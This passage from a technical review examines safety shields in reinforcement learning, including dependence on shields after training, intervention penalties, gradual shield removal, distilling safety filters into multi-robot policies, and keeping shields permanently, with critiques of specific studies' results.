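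Hamilton and colleagues think agents learn better with simplex shields because these shields intervene only at the last moment. The agent can try more of its own actions and collects more varied data, whereas an ASIF shield keeps nudging it away from the boundary, which produces many near-duplicate data points. An ASIF shield is also a form of projection, so it is prone to the action aliasing described earlier.

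This explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two simplex shields, which had the same penalty. The published rewards suggest that penalized agents with the implicit simplex shield also had little incentive to stop relying on it. The penalty was 0.001 points per step for an intervention and at least 0.1 for breaking the speed limit. These agents used the shield on 108 steps per test and lost about 0.11 points in total, while a successful docking was worth about 2.

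The explicit simplex shield, by contrast, seems to have let some speeding through. Unpenalized agents averaged a return of −22.5 with this shield on, and their 242 interventions account for only 0.24 points of that. Most of the rest must come from the speeding penalty, which the evaluation included but their training did not. Agents trained with penalties behind this shield may therefore have received the larger penalty for real violations as well as the tiny one for interventions.

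The three-dimensional task offers some support for this explanation. The implicit simplex shield also left unpenalized agents with a very negative return there (−33.3), and agents trained with penalties docked in 92% of unshielded tests, with about one violation each. But gaps in the shield can't be the whole explanation, because the ASIF shields in two dimensions also seem to have let speeding through, and their penalized agents still depended on them.

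### How much of this is chance?

Hamilton and colleagues also attribute dependence partly to the random seed used in training, citing the large standard deviations in success rates as evidence that some agents in a group became dependent and others did not. But the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its average. At a success rate of 34% it is √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.47, the figure they report, whether each agent docked in about a third of its tests or about a third of the agents always docked and the rest never did.

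Their baselines are better evidence that chance matters. Based on the count of 88 set-ups, they apparently trained new never-shielded agents for each shield comparison. These four groups had the same task and settings, yet their unshielded success rates in two dimensions were 20%, 27%, 37% and 47%. A difference of 20 percentage points between two groups of ten agents may therefore be due to chance. The drop from 96% to 23% is more reliable because both figures come from the same agents, with the shield on and off.

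Training with shields had better results in three-dimensional docking. Without any penalty, PPO agents trained with three of the four shields docked in 44% to 55% of unshielded tests, compared with 23% to 28% for agents that were never shielded. But they broke the speed limit about as often, with 133 to 152 violations per test against 149 to 175.

The fourth shield, the implicit ASIF, overrode the agent on almost every step, and no agent trained with it could dock once it was switched off. Agents trained with a speeding penalty and no shield succeeded 80% of the time, but only 3% of the time when this shield was switched on. These results are stronger evidence that the shield worked badly than that agents came to depend on it.

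The PPO agents that managed the pendulum task with the shield switched off had stopped triggering it by the end of training, even when they weren't penalized for triggering it. The shield kept the pendulum from tilting more than 1 radian, about 57 degrees. The reward was highest, at 5 points per step, when the pendulum stood upright and still, and it fell to about 4 at the limit. An agent that maximized this reward would therefore move away from the hazard even if it had never experienced a violation.

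The one exception was PPO agents trained on records of the executed action instead of the proposed one. They kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps with the shield on, helped by an average of 28 interventions, but failed after about 65 steps on average with it off. SAC agents trained on the same kind of record lasted all 200 steps in both conditions. This fits the difference between on-policy and off-policy algorithms described earlier.

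The SAC results for docking are less useful. In two dimensions, these agents succeeded in at most 3.5% of unshielded tests in any condition, partly because the task's designers chose the rewards with PPO in mind. Some SAC agents had few violations, but this doesn't show that they learned to avoid hazards, because they almost never docked.

### Removing the shield during training

Carr and colleagues removed the shield while the agent was still learning, in six grid tasks where it had incomplete information about its surroundings. The main results come from REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that updates the policy after complete episodes. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, and some lost their shield after 1,000, either suddenly or gradually. The violation counts are averages over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

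| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After sudden removal of the shield, the agents ended up with half as many violations as agents that had never had one. This doesn't show that they learned to avoid hazards while shielded, because they could also learn from every violation after the removal. The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so the 1,867 violations during learning must have occurred in the remaining 4,000. The agents therefore entered a hazard in about 47% of those later episodes. The final 502 violations reflect this experience as well as the shielded training.

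A test comparable to the one in Snake would have required freezing the policy after episode 1,000 and running it without the shield. Carr and colleagues show the switch-off results for individual tasks only as learning curves of reward, which don't give the violation rate at that point. They conclude that agents remain safe after initial training with a shield, but this overstates the results for sudden removal. It would fit agents whose shield was removed gradually much better, provided that the shield was fully off when the violations were counted.

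To remove the shield gradually, Carr and colleagues applied it with probability p, which started at 1 and fell towards 0. This gives the agent occasional experience of hazards while the shield still prevents most accidents. They do not report how many episodes the decline took, or what p was when they counted the 27 and 5 violations. If the shield was still acting most of the time, those counts partly reflect its interventions.

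The paper links the decline in p to the learning rate, which it lists as 0.03 for REINFORCE. If p fell by 0.03 after each episode, the shield was gone after 34 episodes. If p shrank by 3% of its value every 100 episodes, it was still about 0.30 at the end of training. Both schedules are guesses, but they show how much the interpretation depends on the actual schedule.

Without any additional learning, both groups would have attempted unsafe actions equally often, and the shield would have had to prevent 98.6% of the violations to reduce them from 1,867 to 27. Neither of the two schedules above comes close to that rate, which suggests that the agents learned to make fewer unsafe choices. A schedule with a much slower decline would leave the question open.

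Yet it isn't obvious why gradual removal should prevent so many accidents. At the warehouse junction, a robot trained behind a shield may value both the detour and the deadly shortcut at 8.1. If the shield disappears suddenly, the robot falls after about two visits on average, the shortcut's value drops to about −46, and the robot stops choosing it. If the shield still acts 95% of the time, the first fall comes after about 40 visits, but the robot still needs one fall to learn to avoid the shortcut. In this example, gradual removal spreads the accidents over a longer period without reducing their number.

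A neural network that has to learn about many hazards may behave differently. After the shield is suddenly removed, almost half of the episodes end in a violation, and the agent may rarely reach its goal. If the shield is removed gradually, it still corrects most of the agent's mistakes, so the agent keeps getting rewards for completing the task while it learns which actions are dangerous. This could keep the network from losing the useful parts of its policy, but the published experiments don't isolate the effect.

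The gradual-removal and sudden-removal agents may also have received different feedback. In one description of gradual removal, Carr and colleagues give the agent an immediate negative reward for taking an action the shield would have forbidden, and reduce this penalty over time. In another, they only reduce the probability that the shield acts. If the gradual-removal agents received the penalty, they had information that the sudden-removal agents lacked, so their low violation count can't be attributed to gradual removal alone.

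A clearer test would give both groups the same penalties, freeze their policies after training, and run them with p set to exactly 0. It would also compare them after the same number of unshielded episodes, since a fast decline in p gives the agent much more experience without protection than a slow one.

### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is that a shield helps an agent that would otherwise fail to learn the task and harms one that could have mastered it alone. The never-shielded Snake agent won 87% of its games, so it learned a good policy without a shield. In the grid tasks, never-shielded agents still had many violations after training, and the shield gave shielded agents early experience of reaching the goal.

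An example from Carr and colleagues shows why these tasks were difficult without a shield. In the maze of traps, an agent that wasn't sure which column it was in valued moving south at 784, higher than any other direction. When it could tell that it was in the second column, where moving south could lead to a trap, it valued the same move at −456. It had learned that the move was dangerous there, but it still moved south when it was uncertain, because the move was good in the other column. More crashes would not necessarily have made this agent safer.

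Three-dimensional docking also supports the explanation, but only for success at the task. Never-shielded agents without a speeding penalty docked in about a quarter of tests, and training with three of the shields roughly doubled this, but the agents kept speeding. In two dimensions, the never-shielded agents also did poorly, which left plenty of room to improve, but only training with the explicit simplex shield clearly improved unshielded docking. The two ASIF-trained groups did no better than the never-shielded agents.

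The comparison changes again when the reward penalizes speeding. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained this way without a shield mastered the task and had few violations. With an intervention penalty, agents trained with the explicit simplex shield did as well, but those trained with the other three shields had about 150 violations per unshielded test. The agent's ability to learn without a shield was the same in all four cases, so it can't explain why only one shield worked.

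The effect of a shield also depends on the reward. A shield does the most harm to learned avoidance when violations are the agent's main source of information about danger. In Snake, the never-shielded agent lost 100 points for a collision, and the shield hid this penalty completely. In docking without penalties, agents lost nothing by speeding, so shielded and never-shielded agents were similarly unsafe. On the pendulum task, the agent got the most reward far from the hazard, and PPO agents trained on their own proposed actions learned to stay there with or without a shield.

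The results also disagree partly because the shield was withdrawn in different ways. The unshielded tests in Snake and docking measured what agents had learned before the shield was removed, whereas the final violation count in the grid tasks also reflects what they learned afterwards. The Snake agents might have caught up with the never-shielded agent, or even overtaken it, if they had trained for another few thousand games without the shield, but Könighofer and colleagues did not test this.

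*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* reports a more recent result that is closer to the Snake result. The policy was also tested without its filter and had a 98.3% collision rate, which shows that severe dependence on the filter still occurs with current methods. The result doesn't show whether removing the filter gradually would have prevented this dependence.

An experiment to separate these explanations would have to vary task difficulty and the method of removing the shield independently. The grid tasks would be a good start, because Carr and colleagues can make them much easier by letting the agent see the full state. If shielding helps only when the agent struggles to learn alone, its advantage after removal should shrink or disappear in the easier version. Researchers would then count violations from the first unshielded episode, with learning switched off in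 one group and on in another. Comparing the groups would show how much of the avoidance the agent learned while shielded and how much it learned from its first accidents.

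## Teaching avoidance from blocked actions

Designers who can't risk accidents may want to keep the shield on throughout training and still end up with a policy that is safe without it. The agent then has to learn about hazards from the shield itself. The simplest way is to penalize the agent for every override. A more recent method trains the policy to match the shield's decisions, even in states the agent has never visited.

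### What an intervention should cost

At the warehouse junction, the plain shield left both routes with a value of 8.1, so the robot took the deadly shortcut half the time once the shield was gone. Suppose each override now costs the robot a penalty p. The target for the shortcut becomes −p + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 − p, while the detour stays at 8.1. At a temperature of 1, softmax picks the shortcut with probability

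1 / (1 + exp(p))

With a penalty of 1, the robot has a 27% chance of choosing the shortcut, and with a penalty of 10, the chance is about 0.005%. The difference between the two values always equals the penalty, p, regardless of how dangerous the shortcut really is. The robot would therefore learn the same thing about a kerb that would lose it 2 points as about a drop that would lose it 100.

If the penalty for an override is too small, an agent can score higher by relying on the shield. Suppose the robot loses 2 points per trip when it brakes early enough to be sure of stopping in time, while the shield brakes at the last safe moment. If the penalty for an override is 1 point, the robot does better by driving on and letting the shield brake. The spacecraft agents that lost 0.001 points per override may have learned to rely on the shield in a similar way.

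A penalty that is too large can stop the robot from making the trip at all. Early in training, the robot still picks at random at the junction, so arriving there is worth 8.1 − p/2 on average. This is 3.1 with a penalty of 10, so the trip is still worthwhile, but −41.9 with a penalty of 100. If the robot can stay at its charging station for a reward of 0, it may learn to do that before it finds out that the detour avoids the penalty. Penalties between about 5 and 16 avoid both problems here, but designers can rarely calculate such a range in advance.

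The penalty can also fall on actions that are merely risky. Suppose the shield tolerates a 1% risk, so it blocks a ramp where the robot has a 2% chance of falling. If a successful trip over the ramp is worth 12 points, the ramp is worth an average of 0.98 × 12 − 0.02 × 100 ≈ 9.8, more than the detour. A penalty of 10 lowers its value to −1.9, the same as the shortcut, where the robot is certain to fall. The penalized Snake agents had this problem.

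### A robot arm with and without penalties

In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) tested a penalty for safety violations on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to push a peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. Its shield blocked any command that would require the joints to exceed their speed limit, and the arm stayed still for that step. The shield also ended the episode when the contact force exceeded a limit, which counted as a collision. The agent earned 200 points for inserting the peg and, in one of the two conditions, lost 10 for each safety violation.

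They trained eight versions of the agent, which differed in how many settings of the arm's force controller they could adjust. Each version trained three times for 50,000 steps. With the penalty, all eight had fewer collisions. The largest reduction was from 392 to 183 per training session and the smallest from 457 to 451. Across all eight, collisions fell by about 31%. The penalty also sped up learning. For example, one version reached a reward of 100 after about 12,000 steps instead of 20,000.

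The shield registered these collisions only after contact had occurred, so the agents could learn from actual violations as well as from blocked commands. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues counted collisions during training but did not test the finished policies with the shield off. Their experiment therefore shows that a penalty can make training safer and faster, but not whether the agents learned to avoid collisions without the shield.

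### Ending the episode at the override

Even with a penalty at the junction, the shortcut is still credited with the 8.1 points earned on the shield's detour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) keeps the penalty but removes this credit. In its method, SAILR, a backup controller takes over when the agent proposes an unsafe action and brings the agent to safety, but the learner's record ends with the proposed action and a reward of −1. At the junction, the shortcut's value would then be −1 instead of 7.1. With the same penalty of 1, the chance of taking it would fall from 27% to about 0.01%.

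SAILR estimates the probability of a violation if the agent acts now and the backup controller takes over afterwards, then subtracts the probability if the backup acts from the start. It intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose the agent is a robot and the threshold is 5 percentage points. If the robot's command carries a 10% risk and the backup's a 2% risk, the backup takes over. If the robot is already sliding and would fall 90% of the time either way, the difference is close to zero and the robot may try its own action. A rule based on absolute risk would block that action without making the robot any safer.

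Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees for the learned policy with the intervention mechanism switched off. In the simplest case, where the risk estimates are sound and the threshold is zero, these are:

- probability of a violation ≤ the backup controller's probability + ε
- loss of reward compared with any other policy ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

Here ε is how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible return in the altered task, where overrides end the episode. P is the probability, weighted towards early steps in the episode, that the shield would have overridden the policy used for comparison. The second guarantee quantifies the return lost by blocking actions that are merely risky. If the best policies often take actions the shield forbids, P is large and an agent trained this way may fall far short of them.

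The first guarantee limits risk tightly only if the learned policy is nearly optimal. Rewards in SAILR lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the total can reach 100. To limit the additional risk to 10 percentage points, the policy's total must be within 0.1 of the optimum. It is rarely possible to prove that a neural network is this accurate. Wagener and colleagues nevertheless report that, in simulated robot tasks, the learned policies performed well and were safe without intervention, and that training involved far fewer unsafe episodes than standard safe reinforcement learning methods.

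### A penalty that grows with the mistake

If the steering limit is 10 degrees, a fixed penalty is the same for a command of 11 degrees as for one of 80. The agent learns that both are wrong but not which is closer to the limit, so much of the action aliasing remains. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a graded penalty with a shield.

Their shield relies on a *control barrier function*, a function h of the robot's position that is positive in the safe region and zero on its boundary. It permits a velocity v only if

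∇h · v ≥ −α h

The left side is the rate at which h changes. If h is the distance to the edge of the loading dock and α is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. The shield removes just enough of the proposed velocity to meet this limit. If there is only one such constraint, the shield can calculate the correction with a short formula, which is useful when 4,096 simulated robots are training at once.

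The penalty has two parts:

min(∇h · v + α h, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

Here v is the proposed velocity and v_safe the corrected one. The first part is a penalty proportional to the excess speed. The second depends on the size of the correction and never falls below −1. With σ at 0.5 and a limit of 1 metre per second, the parts are −0.5 and about −0.63 if the warehouse robot proposes 1.5 metres per second, and −0.1 and about −0.04 if it proposes 1.1. Because smaller mistakes are penalised less, the learner can use the difference to correct in the right direction.

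Yang and colleagues trained four kinds of agent to cross a two-dimensional area with randomly placed obstacles and tested them in 1,000 new arrangements. Success meant reaching the goal without a collision.

| Training | Success, shield off | Success, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 51.4% | not tested |
| Shield only | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Penalty only | 91.9% | not tested |
| Shield and penalty | 92.7% | 99.0% |

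Agents trained with the shield alone again became severely dependent on it, and without it they did worse than agents that had never had one. The penalty accounts for almost all of the improvement. Agents trained with only the penalty had no shield, but they were still penalized according to how far each action was from a safe one. The difference between their result and that of agents trained with both is small enough to be due to chance. Adding the shield prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It may also have helped when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. In that test, agents running without a shield succeeded 91.7% of the time if they had trained with both and 87.6% if they had trained with the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs, so this 4-point gap could reflect one lucky or unlucky run.

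The weak result of the agents with neither part may also partly reflect their rewards. They lost 1 point for a collision and could earn up to 20 for a single step towards the goal. The safety penalty had a weight of 100, so the proposal of 1.5 metres per second in the example would have lost an agent about 113 points. With a larger penalty for collisions, the results in the first row might have been better.

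Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and then ran it without a shield. It steered around obstacles even when the operator directed it straight at them. For stairs, h was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. On stairs with 30-centimetre risers, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when its policy had been trained without the safety terms, but climbed up and down when the policy had been trained with them. These demonstrations show that the result can carry over to hardware, but they don't separate the effects of the penalty and the shield.

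### Learning only from executed actions

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* uses no intervention penalty. It trains teams of disc-shaped robots to cross a 10-by-10-metre arena without hitting obstacles, walls or each other. During training, a central shield monitors the whole team and corrects all the robots' actions together. After training, the robots have no shield and don't communicate, and in the main version each one senses only what is within about 3 metres.

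The first part of the method is implicit Q-learning on the executed actions. The learner estimates the value V of each state from the actions recorded there, giving a weight of 0.7 to actions that did better than V and 0.3 to those that did worse. The policy then learns to copy the executed actions, each with a weight that grows exponentially with its *advantage*, which is the action's estimated value minus V.

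If a robot proposes a turn of 30 degrees and the shield executes 10, the learner records 10 and pulls the policy towards it. This update doesn't stall where the critic's value estimate is flat, because it uses the executed action as its target instead of following the estimate's slope. Steps with large corrections count up to six times as much as others. The rewards include penalties of 10 to 30 points for collisions, but these never apply while the shield is on, so the policy learns what to do instead of the unsafe action without learning what penalty that action would have brought.

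### Copying the shield where the robots have never been

The second part addresses the coverage gap. At every update, the training program assembles 256 arrangements of the team. Of these, 30% are recorded states, 30% are recorded states with random shifts in position and speed, and 40% are synthetic near-collisions, which need not have occurred in the simulation or anywhere else. To make a near-collision, the program places robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or one another and points them towards it.

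For each arrangement x, a simple controller proposes that every robot head for its goal and move sideways around anything in the way. The shield corrects this proposal, and its answer y becomes the label for the policy to imitate. The loss is the average squared difference between the policy's action and the shield's answer, measured as a fraction of the largest possible action:

L = E [ average over robots i of ‖π(oᵢ) − yᵢ(x)‖² / u_max² ]

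Here oᵢ is what robot i observes and u_max is the limit on its action. If a robot can accelerate at up to 6 metres per second squared and its policy is off by 0.6, the loss for that robot is 0.1² = 0.01. The paper calls this *off-support safety-filter distillation*. "Off-support" means that the states lie outside the recorded data. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss, the loss from the first part, and two smaller terms. One penalises actions that break the shield's constraints, and the other keeps the robots exploring.

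The program never carries out the policy's uncorrected action, so training stays free of collisions. This is the main difference from DAgger.

### From the loss to a collision probability

The paper proves that a small loss limits the danger once the shield is gone. The proof is simplest for robots that control their velocity directly. Let ν be the amount by which the policy breaks one of the shield's constraints, so a robot approaching an obstacle 0.1 metres per second too fast has a ν of 0.1. If the shield's action obeys the constraint, ν is at most a small constant times the distance between the policy's action and the shield's. A small loss therefore keeps ν small on average over the training arrangements.

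The next step connects ν to the distance from the hazard. With time steps of length Δt, the barrier function after t steps satisfies

h(t) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵗ h(0) − Δt Σ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ ν(t − 1 − k)

where the sum runs over k from 0 to t − 1. In the experiments, α was 3 per second and Δt was 0.05 seconds, so the effect of each mistake shrinks by 15% per step. After ten steps, about a fifth of it is left. A robot that always approached 0.1 metres per second too fast would use up at most 0.1 / 3 metres, or 3.3 centimetres, of its 7.5-centimetre safety margin around obstacles, however long it ran. Errors in imitation learning can snowball, but here they fade as long as ν itself stays small.

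Whether ν stays small depends on where the deployed robots go. If they visit no set of states more than C times as often as the training arrangements contain it (the coverage assumption),

probability of a collision at a given step ≤ C · E[ν²] / (αρ)²

for each constraint, where ρ is the safety margin and the average is over the training arrangements. In this method, the designers choose the arrangements and can include states that ordinary shielded data lack.

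The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. In the paper's audit, the typical ν of velocity-controlled robots with local sensing was about 0.05 metres per second. The proof needs only a ratio of average squared violations in place of C, and the largest value measured for obstacles and walls was 0.83. With these figures, the bound is about 4% per step. The bound for a whole episode is this figure multiplied by the number of steps, so it passes 100% after about 25 steps, while an episode can last 1,000. The loss is more useful for ranking policies. Across 21 trained policies, its rank correlation with the collision rate was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order.

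For robots that control their acceleration, the corresponding bound has an extra term that can use up most of the safety margin. The paper therefore relies on tests for these robots, including the ablation and the tests on real drones.

### Taking the method apart

With local sensing, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 unshielded episodes with one or three robots, so its true collision rate is unlikely to be above about 0.2%. A version that observed the whole arena collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting.

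The ablation used that setting, with three robots and four obstacles, and then ran the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles. All figures are averages over three training runs with 100 test episodes each, without the shield.

| Training behind the shield | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
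| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Standard actor-critic and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

In the first two rows, the shield kept near-collisions out of the data in the same way, but the second learner never assigned a value to the unsafe proposals that the shield had corrected. This change cut collisions from 98.3% to 8.0%, so the missing penalty for unsafe actions explains most of the failure in the setting where the robots had trained. With 16 robots, both policies collided in every episode, so correct credit did not help in crowded states that neither policy had seen. When training also included the shield's responses at synthetic near-collisions, the 16-robot collision rate fell to 7.0%, which is strong evidence of a coverage gap.

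The results don't fully separate the two causes. With distillation, the standard actor-critic also had no collisions with three robots, even though it still gave false credit to unsafe proposals. The shield's answers give the policy an action to take in a dangerous state, so they can override false credit as well as fill in missing states. The methods in the first two rows also differ in how the policy learns from its value estimates, as well as in which actions they evaluate.

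Robots trained by distillation alone had the fewest collisions in episodes with 16 robots, but they reached fewer goals. They learn to imitate a simple controller with the shield's corrections and have no reward signal to help them improve on it. Adding rewards makes the robots more effective but somewhat less safe. When distillation had a fifth of its usual weight, the robots reached 97.9% of their goals in the training setting and still had no collisions there, but 36% of episodes with 16 robots ended in a collision. At twice the usual weight, 1.3% of those episodes did. This variation is larger than the difference between 7.0% and 13.0%, so the results provide little evidence about which learning algorithm is better when combined with distillation.

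Some of the unreached goals are due to the crowded scenes, since even the shield reached only 95% of goals in the hardest setting. Where two obstacles leave a narrow gap, the policy with local sensing waits instead of cutting into the safety margin.

### The comparison with CBF-RL

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* also reports results for CBF-RL. A single robot trained this way with local sensing collided in at most 2.7% of episodes and reached about 99% of its goals. With three acceleration-controlled robots and four obstacles, collisions occurred in 44.0% of episodes and the robots reached only 11.4% of their goals. The paper attributes this to the penalty, which discourages robots from approaching anything, even though every route through a crowded crossing leads close to something. These robots reached no more than 13% of their goals even with the shield on,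 so dependence on the shield alone does not explain their poor performance.

However, the paper tested its own reimplementation of the method. Yang and colleagues designed the original for a single robot and trained it with PPO, whereas the reimplementation used a multi-robot form of soft actor-critic. Its penalty weight was whichever of three values gave the fewest collisions, based on one training run each, and that criterion can favour robots that hardly move. The comparison shows that a penalty that works for one robot can fail for a team, but a version tuned for teams might do considerably better.

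### Larger teams and real drones

Each robot's network accepts any number of neighbours, so a policy trained with three robots can run on a larger team without changes. In tests with two obstacles, teams of up to eight had no collisions. When starting points and goals were random, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes with up to 16 robots and in 3.3% with 20. In a harder layout, where all robots started on a circle and crossed through the middle, collisions occurred only in teams of more than 12.

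Running without the shield also saves time. The central shield takes 16.9 milliseconds to correct the actions of 20 robots, about a third of the interval between decisions, and it must first collect every robot's position and proposed action. The policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot, regardless of team size.

The policies also flew groups of three and five small Crazyflie quadrotors around stacks of buckets, without a shield or further training. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and a ground computer ran the policy. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other. The flights ran slower than the simulation, and the policy received a radius for each bucket stack nearly twice the real one. In four flights, a drone entered this padded zone, so the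 padding probably prevented some contacts.

### What the shield has to provide

Distillation needs a shield that can be queried in any state, including those no robot has visited. A program that calculates corrections from positions and speeds can answer hundreds of such queries per update. A human supervisor can't, and a shield that depends on live sensor readings would need those readings to be simulated. The designers must also know how to construct a dangerous state, which is easy for discs in an arena but much harder when the agent sees the world through a camera.

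Even a good shield can't always find a safe action. In some synthetic arrangements, robots were heading for an obstacle too fast to stop in time with any permitted acceleration. The action the shield returned then violated its own constraint, and the policy could learn only the least bad response.

The policy also learns the shield's mistakes, such as a misplaced edge on the warehouse map. A distilled policy can replace a shield that is too slow or too expensive to run, but it is not an independent safeguard when used alongside the shield.

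Within these limits, an agent can learn avoidance without experiencing a near-miss. The clearest case is the policy trained by distillation alone. The shield did step in while the robots were collecting data, but the policy didn't learn from the outcomes of those episodes. It learned only from the actions the shield gave for the recorded positions and for near-collisions that had never taken place. It still had no collisions in the setting it trained in and few with 16 robots.

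## Keeping the shield on after training

Distillation is worth the trouble only if the shield must be removed, because an agent that keeps its shield may never need to avoid hazards by itself. All four Snake agents won more than 90% of their games with the shield on, however badly they did without it. Some researchers now recommend a permanent shield as the standard way to build a safe agent, and they have a theorem to support it.

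### The separation theorem

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a good enough shield does not reduce performance in the long run, though designers often assume that it will.

Their starting point is the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid every hazard forever. For the warehouse robot, this includes every position and speed from which it can still stop before the edge. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the agent in this set. A *perfect* shield φ meets two conditions in every state s of the set:

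- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

An overcautious shield fails the second condition. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the shield don't change over time.

Under these assumptions, no training episode ever reaches a hazard, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the shield. The main result concerns performance. If a policy's return behind the shield is within ε of the best possible, then the policy and shield together are within ε of the best return that any perfectly safe policy could earn. The proof rests on one equation:

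max over all proposals a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe actions a of Q(s, a)

A perfect shield maps the set of all proposals onto exactly the set of safe actions. Choosing the best proposal therefore gives the same optimal values as choosing the best safe action. This result doesn't limit how long training takes, so action aliasing can still slow down a gradient-based learner.

The theorem doesn't cover the policy without its shield. At the warehouse junction, the shield makes the robot take the detour even if it proposes the deadly shortcut, so both proposals are worth 8.1. A robot that proposes the shortcut on every visit is therefore optimal with the shield on, but it falls the first time it visits the junction with the shield off.

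An intervention penalty would change this. Oh and colleagues don't use one, but their definitions imply a bound on overrides. A perfect shield never corrects a safe proposal, so an agent can earn the best safe return without incurring any penalties. If each override carries a penalty p and the policy is within ε of the best penalized return, the expected number of overrides (discounted like the rewards) is at most ε/p. If ε is 1 point, a penalty of 10 gives a bound of 0.1 overrides. The spacecraft study's penalty of 0.001 gives a bound of 1,000, which hardly restricts the agent.

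Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive in fast circles inside a square wall. Computing a perfect shield is impractical beyond about six continuous state dimensions, and the car's observations have 40 or 72, so they trained two approximate shields. One used a learned estimate of whether an action was safe. The other simulated up to 100 steps of a backup controller to check that the car could still stop.

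The simulating shield allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other shield allowed some, but fewer than two standard methods without a shield. Final returns with either shield matched or exceeded those of the standard methods. The simulating shield's perfect record depends on a stationary car being safe, which isn't true of an aircraft. Oh et al. did not test the trained policies with the shield off.

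### Training with the shield that will stay

A designer who plans to keep the shield could still train the agent without it and add it afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* tests this in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each tries to cross the line at the opponent's end of a field 5.2 metres long. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

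The paper's method first trains a shield against an opponent that tries to force a failure. It then trains the playing policy with this shield on and no penalty for interventions. Four comparison methods were trained without a shield, then tested both with and without this one.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Safe games, shield off | Wins, shield on | Safe games, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
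| With the shield | not tested | not tested | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Violation limit in each policy update | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Violation limit with adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the shield after training made the robots safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, it lowered the win rate of robots whose training episodes had ended at violations from 68.1% to 46.0% without making them safer.

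According to the paper, these robots keep proposing unsafe actions, which the shield interrupts, whereas a robot trained behind the shield learns to "cooperate with the filter". The win rates fit this explanation, but the paper doesn't report how often the shield intervened. A robot may also cooperate by relying on the shield to brake at the right moment. Without a penalty for overrides, it has a reason to avoid them only when they reduce its chance of winning.

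Even with the shield on, 10% of games ended in a violation. In trials against a human, a real robot trained this way reached the line in seven of ten attacks and the best comparison method did so in five, but ten attempts are too few to show which method is better.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from training with the shield. They trained a shield and a task policy together on the car-and-circle task. The return was 19.20 when the policy learned through the shield and 8.96 when it didn't. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering protected areas, the share of safe episodes rose from 80.37% without a shield to 99.95% with one, and the robot kept 97% of its return.

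Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran their trained policies with and without the shield. Their simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so tracking it perfectly would have broken the rules. The intervention penalty was the squared size of the shield's correction, multiplied by a weight. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return, shield on | Return, shield off | Training steps in violation |
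|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No shield, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Shield, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Shield, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Shield, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Shield, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With the shield on, the penalty weight makes little difference. Drones trained with a weight of 10 score about 3 points lower than those trained with a weight of 1, which is well within the spread of about 14 points between test flights. With the shield off, drones trained with the two smaller weights can barely follow the path, while those trained with a weight of 10 fly as well as they did with it on.

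However, a policy with a high return can still be unsafe. All the policies broke the constraints once the shield was off, although higher penalty weights led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the shield on even after training with a penalty.

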